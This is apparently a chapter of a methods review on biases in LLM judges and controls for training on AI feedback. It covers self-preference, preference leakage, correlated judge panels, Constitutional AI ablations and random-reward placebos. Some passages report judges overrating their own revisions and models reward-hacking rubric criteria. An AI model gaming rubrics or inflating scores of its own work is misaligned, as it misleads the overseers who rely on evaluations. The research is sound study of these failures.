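Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions, scoring each text hundreds of times. The first prompt contained nothing about earlier versions, the second identified the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was really a random number below the pass mark of 4. The table compares the third condition with the first.

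| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

This bias would make critique-and-revise look less effective than it is. A judge that sees that a weak draft got 2 out of 5 may score a real improvement too low. The experiment used only failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a high earlier score would have the opposite effect. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole change.

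Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's scores for one piece of creative writing, chosen because the effect on it was large. The average was 5.00 with no information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt gave an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But for a summary, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one.

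Calling a text a revision slightly lowered its score here, while the note about careful revision raised scores in Xu's experiment. The judges and texts were different, but the wording may also explain the opposite results. "Carefully revised and professionally refined" is praise, whereas "this is a revision" could suggest that an earlier version wasn't good enough. Llama 3.1 8B, which responded strongly to the praise, hardly reacted to the earlier scores. Revision labels probably don't have a single effect that researchers could measure once and subtract from every study.

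The team also tested GPT-4.1 on messages that human reviewers had checked for compliance with a company's rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 48 of these correctly with no extra information, 51 when told it was looking at a revision, and only 25 when shown the older model's wrong label. A judge in a revision loop could pass on an early mistake in the same way.

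Telling the judge to ignore the information does not reliably work. On the summary, an explicit warning barely changed the drop in GPT-4.1's score (0.46 points instead of 0.43), and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better on 219 other messages, which the older model had classified correctly. Without the warning, a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and safer.

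### Wording that gives the revision away

Removing labels and scores may not hide which answer was revised, because the revised text can contain clues. In the train example, a revised answer might begin "Apologies for the earlier error" or "Upon review, the journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes". A judge could recognise the revision from that wording, much as an assessor can identify a patient's treatment when the patient mentions it. Ye and colleagues' example of a refined answer starts with "Upon careful review".

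Such phrases can also affect the score directly, and may lower it. Ye and colleagues rewrote answers in cheerful, angry, sad or fearful tones, and the judges generally preferred the neutral versions. An apology is much milder than these rewrites, but it might still lower the score slightly. In Xu's tests, "citation needed" markers, the closest thing to a hedge, lowered the average score by 0.79 points. A critique that leads a model to admit what it can't support may therefore make an answer more honest but reduce its score.

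The obvious remedy is to edit out the clues. Deleting an opening apology is easy and changes little else, but other traces may run through the whole text. In their study of research proposals, Chae and colleagues used a single model, which was not one of the judges, to rewrite all the proposals in a uniform style. Rewriting both drafts and revisions this way would hide many of the clues, but the rewriting model might also correct mistakes in the drafts or blur improvements in the revisions.

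Rewriting may not restore the original score either. Xu and colleagues took answers that had lost at least two points when labelled as raw AI output, and had a model rewrite them to neutralise the label. This closed only 15% of the gap between the labelled and unlabelled scores. Deleting the label would have closed all of it, since the label was the only difference between the two versions, but someone who doesn't know which words influenced the judge can't know what to delete.

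### Length and length-controlled win rates

Length is the hardest clue to remove, because critiques often ask for more detail. Length can also sway a judge that can't tell which answer was revised.

Judges differ in how they respond to length. When Ye and colleagues lengthened answers without improving them, the six judges kept their original verdict in 88% to 98% of cases, compared with at least 97% when the answers were unchanged. As the added text grew longer, some judges favoured the padded answers and others turned against them. A correction worked out for one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

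A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the revision would win if both answers were equally long. In its simplest form, researchers fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{revision wins})}{P(\text{draft wins})} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta L$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the number of extra words in the revision, $\beta$ is the advantage that goes with each extra word, and $\alpha$ is the advantage that remains at equal length. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. Dubois and colleagues developed a version in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to instructions. Their version also adjusts for each instruction's difficulty and limits the influence of very large length differences.

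Suppose a typical revision is 100 words longer than its draft and wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. If the regression attributes 0.65 of this to the extra 100 words, 0.20 remains. The length-controlled win rate is then 55%, so the revision's margin above 50% falls from 20 percentage points to 5.

But some of it may have been real. If the critique points out that the traveller has to change trains, the revision needs another sentence to say so, which makes it both longer and more useful. $\beta$ measures only how much more often longer revisions win, so it combines the judge's preference for length with real improvements in the longer revisions. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero then estimates how well revisions do when they add no length, which is unfair to any method that works by finding omissions. In Self-Refine's concept-coverage task, for example, a text that includes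 more of the required concepts will usually need more words.

A critique can improve an answer partly by making it longer, so adjusting for length removes that part of the effect. When an advantage survives the adjustment, as it did for both of Lee's trained models, length alone probably doesn't explain it. When the advantage disappears, it could mean either that the judge was rewarding padding or that the revisions improved by saying more.

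Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the judge's taste for length on answers padded without new content, then subtracting only that effect. Xu's tests suggest that this would need some care. Llama 3.1 8B gave slightly longer answers 0.16 points more but shorter ones 0.60 points less, although human raters considered the reworded answers about as good as the originals. The formula above treats lengthening one answer and shortening the other by the same amount as equivalent, which may not be true of a judge like this. (The longer and shorter versions may also have differed from the originals by different numbers of words.)

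Researchers can also change the comparator instead of adjusting the score. If revisions average 250 words, they can ask the model for a 250-word answer from the start, with no critique, and have the judge compare the two. That answer has as much room as the revision for a sentence about changing trains, but the revision can still win if the critique prompted the model to include one.

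## Judges that favour answers like their own

A judge that can't identify which answer is the revision may still favour it because it resembles what the judge would have written. Hiding names doesn't prevent this. For example, a model that tends to open with the conclusion and end with a warning may also give high scores to answers that do the same.

The problem is greatest when the same model writes, critiques, revises and judges an answer. Suppose that the model in the train example favours explanations that set out every step, but its draft leaves some out. As critic it identifies the gaps, as reviser it fills them, and as judge it gives the new version a higher score. The score would rise even if the traveller wanted only the number. A general bias towards its own work would mostly cancel out, since the same model wrote both versions, but a bias towards the changes it recommends as critic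 would not.

A judge can also favour an answer because it contains an error the judge would make itself. A model that wrongly puts the journey at 4 hours 25 minutes may give that answer, find no fault with it on review and mark it correct. Using a closely related model as the judge, such as another version of the same model, may not help much, because related models can share both preferences and errors.

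Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. To measure it, researchers need a way to determine how good the answers are.

### Eight models rank one another's answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from 1 (best) to 8, without names and in random order.

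Their main measure is Answer Rank Bias. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, the bias of judge $j$ on that question is

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

Suppose a judge ranks its own answer second, and the other seven judges rank the same answer 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The average of those seven ranks is 4, so the Answer Rank Bias is 4 − 2 = +2. A good answer doesn't raise the bias score just by being good, because its quality affects both terms.

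All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average ranks in the table follow from the win rates and bias scores that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
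| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges ranked them slightly below average. Claude Opus 5 has a much lower bias score, but its score couldn't have been much higher because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. It could move them up by at most about one position, and it moved them up by nearly that much.

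Win rates and raw scores can both mislead as measures of a judge's bias towards its own answers. Opus ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges mostly agreed. Qwen 3.8 27B did so only 18.8% of the time, yet it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition.

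Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, with an average bias of 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. On another 200 questions, attaching the models' names to the answers reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so names can't be the main cause. Chae and colleagues found that labels raised scores, but their labels directly identified the judge's own work, and a model may not recognise its own product name. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

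However, Answer Rank Bias measures disagreement between judges, and the outside judges may be wrong. If Sol has information about a new treatment that the other models lack, it will recommend the treatment and rank that answer highly, with good reason. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded physician review, so the size of the bias is clearer than how much of it is error.

### Votes for equally wrong answers

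*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference. Those studies looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, and counted the judge's votes for its own answer as bias. But a model that gets a question wrong is often a poor judge of answers to it. If it wrongly calculates that a train journey takes 4 hours 25 minutes, it may vote for that answer no matter which model wrote it.

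They therefore added an "evaluator quality baseline". On each question the judge first compares its own inferior answer with a better one from a reference model. It then makes the same comparison with a third model's answer, also inferior to the reference, in place of its own. Self-preference is the difference between the two votes:

$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for own inferior answer}) - P(\text{vote for another's inferior answer}).$$

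Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way. Most of the judges were open models from 2024, so they were much weaker than the judges in the clinical study.

| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
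| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure of 89.6% in two ways. In the abstract, they apply it to the results that stayed statistically significant, while in the introduction they present it as the share of measured self-preference explained by the judges' uncertainty. The results support the description in the introduction. For each combination of judge and dataset, they calculated the percentage by which the apparent bias fell when they subtracted the baseline. The average fall is 89.6% across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries.

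Some of those falls exceed 100% because the judge voted for its own inferior answers less often than for other models' inferior answers. Capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Across the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own inferior answers 39% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 34% of the time. Earlier methods would have counted all 39% as self-preference, but only about 5 percentage points depended on the judge having written the answer.

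After the correction, the remaining preference was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. It also tended to be larger in more capable models, which researchers are more likely to choose as judges. On general knowledge, for example, it was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B but close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. An average over many small models may therefore be a poor guide to the preference in the judges people now use.

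Another limit is that the test measures only whether a judge favours its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers, so it counts a preference for familiar kinds of wrong answer as ordinary error. Both preferences harm a critique-and-revise loop. A model that gives a third of its votes to other models' inferior answers judges revisions poorly even if it doesn't particularly favour its own.

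### Separating bias from superiority

Psychotherapy researchers have similarly debated whether a researcher's allegiance to a therapy biases the results or reflects the therapy's true efficacy. Comparing equally wrong answers helps separate bias from real differences in quality, much as Munder and colleagues did by comparing trauma therapies thought to be equally effective. But the therapies may still differ in efficacy, and one wrong answer can contain better reasoning than another.

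Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used answers of equal quality instead of equally wrong ones. They had 20 models answer 100 questions and treated two answers as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one in both orders. The baseline was how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when both came from other models.

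Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. But the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini correlated only moderately with each other (0.66), so answers rated equal could still differ in quality. LongCat's answers may have had merits that the two scorers missed, and Claude may have detected faults in its own. To find out, Yang and colleagues would have needed outside judges to compare the same pairs.

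Human ratings offer another check. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control judges. The result was positive for most judge-model pairs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar calculation for answers from three models, with no significant preference in any of the three families. These studies suggest that some self-preference is real bias by human standards, but that its size and even its direction depend on the judge, so it would be unsafe to subtract one standard correction from every study.

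### Family resemblance

Judges may also favour answers from other models in their own family. In the clinical study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. But that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show that judges favoured the other model in their family.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) never let a judge score its own text. Judges from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. Judges gave more support to answers from their own family than other judges did, and the difference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

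Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this comparison makes Qwen's judge look biased by 16 points (62.0% against 46.0%) and Yi's look impartial (49.7% against 50.1%). The other three judges in each case gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's 42.1%, so Qwen's and Yi's judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

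Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because the text is more predictable to them. A judge model assigns a probability to each token of an answer, and the typical probability was about twice as high for text from its own family. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since predictable text might also have other qualities that judges favour. Testing for causation would require an experiment that changes an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

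In the blind part of the story-sentence experiment by Chae and colleagues, the models had no control over the wording. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point out of seven, but nearly every other judge liked Kimi's selections too. After controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and without two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made the selections about half the time, five times the rate expected by chance. These results are consistent with a preference for familiar writing, since recognisable habits were apparently not enough to produce self-preference without the models' writing style, at least on this unusual task.

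### Preference leakage

A model can also acquire another model's style through training. This matters for critique-and-revise because developers may train a new model on the revised answers, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, and then evaluate it with a model related to the reviser. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the judge's resulting bias towards the new model "preference leakage", after data leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data.

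GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of smaller "student" models were then trained on each set of answers. The three original models judged the students against one another. The leakage score for a pair of judges is based on how much each judge favours its own student. For each student, it takes the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own judge exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, and the score is the mean of these two percentages. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the percentage for that student is 20%, because 60% is 20% above the average of 50%.

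With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Leakage is therefore common but not inevitable. Li and colleagues then used the Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini to vary the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

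| Relationship or training method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but an older or newer series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to AI feedback, since the student learned from a model's choices rather than its writing. The lower score in that row suggests that a student picks up more of a model's style by copying its text than by learning its preferences, although this was a single experiment with one kind of student.

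The judges identified their own students' answers about as well as chance, or worse. A small classifier trained for the task was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers had distinctive features even though the judges couldn't tell whose they were. In another test, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the meaning. This lowered the bias score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Rewriting therefore removed more of this bias than hiding names could have, but about half remained.

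### Ten rounds of self-refinement

In an early study, *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) warned that the problem could grow as a model keeps revising. They had six models translate, write and solve mathematics problems, then refine their work for up to ten rounds. They defined self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus a score from a person, an answer key or an automatic measure.

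In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about diabetic mice. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a human rater and GPT-4 both gave the first version −11. After two refinements, the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave its translation 0. It had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the translation still called the mice rats and reversed what the original said about their diabetes.

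A graduate student also rated 50 translations from each of three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini) before and after ten rounds of refinement. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ones grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human ratings did not measurably improve. The later translations did score higher on an automatic measure of fluency, so refinement had changed something readers might like, but it had not made the translations more accurate.

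Some of this growth would have occurred without any self-preference, because Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Suppose every version has a true score of −11, and an unbiased but inaccurate judge is equally likely to give each one −13 or −9. The average score is −11 for one version, −10 for the better-scoring of two, and close to −9 for the best-scoring of many. The gap between the chosen translation's score and its true quality grows even though the translation never improves. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when models chose the translation they scored highest from a set of fresh ones. For Llama 2 7B, the gap rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

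An outside judge would also produce this overestimate if it both selected the revisions and reported the final score. Using a second judge for the final score would remove most of it, provided the two judges made different errors. Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring a model's taste for its own wording. Models paraphrased an outside system's translations without trying to improve them. The paraphrases generally did worse on the automatic measure, but the models' scores became more generous relative to that measure.

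The models improved when the feedback came from a program that could compare the translation with a correct one. The program reported the location, type and severity of each error but not how to fix it. In the mouse example, the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. These models are old, and current ones may notice such errors without help, but the contrast still shows that scores can rise without quality improving.

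### What outside panels and checkable answers repair

The simplest fix is to exclude from judging the models that wrote, criticised or revised the answers, along with other models from the same families. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. Even on a panel, one judge from the same family as a candidate can change a close result. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one such judge reached a different verdict from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

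An outside panel removes the advantage that one model gets from its own judge, but it can't remove mistakes or tastes that all the judges share. If judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges provide about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

judges with unrelated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about $3/(1+2\times0.56) = 1.4$ independent ones. Choosing different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own.

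Adding weaker models to form a panel of 11 increased its independence to the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. More independent errors help a panel only if its judges don't make too many of them. Hossain and colleagues also found that treating every vote as independent made inconclusive comparisons appear statistically significant in up to 28% of their tests. Researchers should therefore count each question once in their statistics, however many judges voted on it.

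Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got similar results with nine judges from seven families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The best single judge roughly equalled the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. (It took the human labels to identify the best judge, so a researcher without labels might still be better off with the panel.)

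The worry with critique-and-revise is that a revision may make an answer more like typical AI writing without improving it. Every AI judge on the panel might prefer the revision, and their agreement would look like strong evidence of improvement. Only human judges or an outcome that doesn't depend on the models' opinions could reveal the mistake.

Where an answer key exists, grading against it avoids this problem, but only for what the key covers. For example, a key can show whether a revised answer gives the right journey time, but not whether its explanation is clearer.

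A small set of human judgements can help where there is no answer key. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. Li and colleagues tried something similar on answers from models trained on GPT-4's output. As judge, GPT-4 wrongly favoured these models' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals'. Asking it to avoid the bias left the gap at 18.3 points, while a correction based on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. But people's tastes differ, so they may disagree about which answer is better. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so a small human sample may be too noisy to detect a modest gain from critique.

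## Controls for training on AI feedback

Most of the controls described so far apply to a model with fixed weights. Training on AI feedback changes the weights, and a model can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the feedback's content.

Suppose developers give a model 1,000 timetable questions, have it criticise and revise its answers, and train it on the revisions. Its accuracy on new timetable questions rises from 70% to 80%. The critiques may have taught it to check its arithmetic, but there are other possibilities:

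- A stronger model wrote the critiques or revisions, and the trained model is copying better answers.
- The model has seen 1,000 more timetable questions, and any training on them would have helped.
- It has learned to write its answer in the form that the marking program expects.
- It now gives more reliably an answer that it could already reach on a good attempt, which researchers call sharpening.
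- The second test came out higher by chance.

A frozen control is a copy of the model that takes the same tests without the additional training. It shows how much scores vary by chance, but it can't show how much of a trained model's improvement comes from seeing extra examples or becoming familiar with the format. To measure those effects, researchers need a second model that gets the same training with uninformative feedback, like İşcan's adapter trained on shuffled error descriptions.

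### Constitutional AI without the critiques

The original Constitutional AI paper contains an early dismantling study. Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes revise harmful answers, either after writing a critique or directly. A 52-billion-parameter preference model then scored the revisions for harmlessness. Revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher for smaller models, but only slightly higher for larger ones.

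The version without critiques still included an instruction to remove any harmful, unethical or illegal content, which is most of what a critique of a reply about hacking a neighbour's wifi would say. A small model may need the fault spelled out before it can fix it, while a large one can manage with the instruction alone. Writing a critique also takes an extra model call, so the larger models gained little from that extra computation either. Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

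However, they compared only the revisions and did not report training a model on those written without critiques. They used critiques in the rest of the paper, partly because critiques make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Critiques made little difference to the large models' training data, but we do not know whether that difference would have mattered after training.

They also varied the number of principles, which had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to produce more varied revisions, which might help in the second stage, but did not measure this. Harmlessness scores kept rising over four rounds of revision, while helpfulness scores fell.

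In the second stage, the form of the labels mattered as well as the preferences they expressed. Bai and colleagues got much better results from probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.2 than from all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 made the trained model less extreme without changing which answers the feedback model preferred.

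Different starting points also confound the paper's main comparison, between AI feedback and human feedback. All the models used the same prompts during reinforcement learning, but the AI-feedback models started from a model already trained on revisions, while the human-feedback models started from one that wasn't. It is therefore unclear from the results how much of the difference came from the source of the feedback.

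### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran a cleaner test of what the principles contribute. They trained two preference models on the same questions and pairs of answers, changing only the constitution that the feedback model used to choose between the answers. One constitution had specific principles against five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The other had essentially one principle, to do what is best for humanity, worded in nine ways.

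The 175-billion-parameter model trained on the general principle did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles at spotting some of these traits. It was weakest on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. This is plausible, since it is hard to say what such statements have to do with the good of humanity. The general principle did better than the specific ones on ordinary harmfulness.

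The size of the preference model made a large difference. With specific principles, a model with 52 billion parameters could handle the easier traits, such as a stated desire for survival, but the general principle was effective only at 175 billion. The smaller models learned from the same labels as the large one, so worse labels can't explain their failure. They seem to have been unable to infer from those labels what the principle implied.

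Kundu and colleagues also kept the constitution and the labelling model fixed and varied the model that wrote the answers. Preference models trained on answers from a 6.4-billion-parameter model were better than those trained on answers from much larger models, perhaps because the smaller model's answers were more varied. The gain from the same source of feedback can therefore depend on which answers it labels.

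*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a full constitution of 58 principles with a selection of 15. The researchers used each set to choose between pairs of answers in 11,230 conversations, then trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set's choices.

| Test | Untrained on principles | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
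| Refusing misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Wrongly refusing safe requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| School mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Both models became safer, and dropping three-quarters of the principles did little or no harm. But it's doubtful that the models improved by learning the principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a judge compare each model's answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of the comparisons, so they had become slightly worse by the standard of their own constitution. The model with 15 principles won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 21% on ethical sensitivity, although both principles were in its constitution. The judge was itself a small Llama model, so these win rates may be unreliable. However, they fit a simpler explanation,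 that both models learned a cautious style of answer from the conversations, regardless of which principles were used to select them.

### What the labelling model already prefers

Training a model with irrelevant principles would test that account directly. None of these studies reports doing so, but *C3AI* provides some indirect evidence about labels. When a small Llama model chose between answers using one principle at a time, its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average. With a principle about giving priority to loved ones, which seems irrelevant to most of the conversations, they matched 62.2% of the time. The model may have been relying largely on its own standard for a good answer.

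Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They derived constitutions from people's preferences, then tested how well a model given a constitution could reproduce those preferences. For ordinary preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. When the researchers reversed all the preferences, GPT-4o agreed with only 34% of them without a constitution, but with 61% when given a constitution describing them. GPT-3.5 could not follow the reversed principles and did no better than chance.

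A constitution can therefore change many of the labels when it contradicts what a capable model already prefers. Most published constitutions ask for helpful, honest and harmless answers, which such models tend to prefer anyway. Replacing those principles with irrelevant ones might therefore change few labels and barely affect training. Findeis and colleagues tested only the labelling, however.

Different models also apply the same constitution differently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and Findeis (2026) found that two models agreed on 73% of their votes. The same model agreed with itself only 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than different values. A training gain attributed to a constitution is partly due to the model that applied it.

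More specific criteria seem to have more influence. A rubric is a list of criteria written for a single question, such as the symptoms a medical answer should mention. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained with such rubrics did better on a medical benchmark than models trained without them. Models trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for models trained with rubrics that had only the essential criteria.

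A model trained on a rubric may not learn what the developers wanted. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% when the criteria rewarded an answer for containing something. For criteria that penalised errors and other faults, the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The models learned to include more, but not to make fewer mistakes. The criteria clearly affected the training, but a single average score could have hidden that results improved on only one kind of criterion.

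### A critic that is stronger than the teacher

Many early open models first imitated demonstrations from a teacher model, then went through reinforcement learning on a critic's preferences. The teacher was often GPT-3.5 and the critic GPT-4. A gain in the second step could therefore come from training on feedback, or simply from the switch to GPT-4.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They found that the gain from the second step was almost entirely due to the use of a weaker teacher in the first step. Models that only imitated GPT-4's demonstrations did better than models trained with the existing two-step procedures. Using a weaker teacher is the training counterpart of using a weak first prompt, because the comparison condition lacks something that the feedback condition has.

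These models are now old, and Sharma and colleagues found that the results varied with the model being trained, the critic and the method of evaluation. Their explanation can't cover every case, because Lee and colleagues found a clear gain even when the labeller was the same size as the model being trained. But Sharma and colleagues' result still means that a study should report how well the model would have done by imitating the critic.

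### Random rewards

Random rewards are a very simple placebo for reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward, including random ones. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
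| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's attempts | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain shown in the first row, so someone who saw only that row would overestimate how much the model had learned from being told which answers were right. However, rewards of this kind mostly failed with models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

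Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out a tendency the Qwen model already had. The model often worked through problems by writing computer code without running it, and it performed better when it did. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training, even when the rewards were uninformative.

Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction even though they should encourage and discourage each kind of answer equally often. The likely reason is clipping, which limits how far each training update can change the probability of a token. Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, and on balance it reinforces what the model already tends to write. Accuracy rises if those habits are good, but Llama and OLMo had fewer useful habits to reinforce.

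In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed that Qwen had also seen many of the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could often reproduce the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. These explanations are compatible, since training could bring out both a useful habit and a memorised answer.

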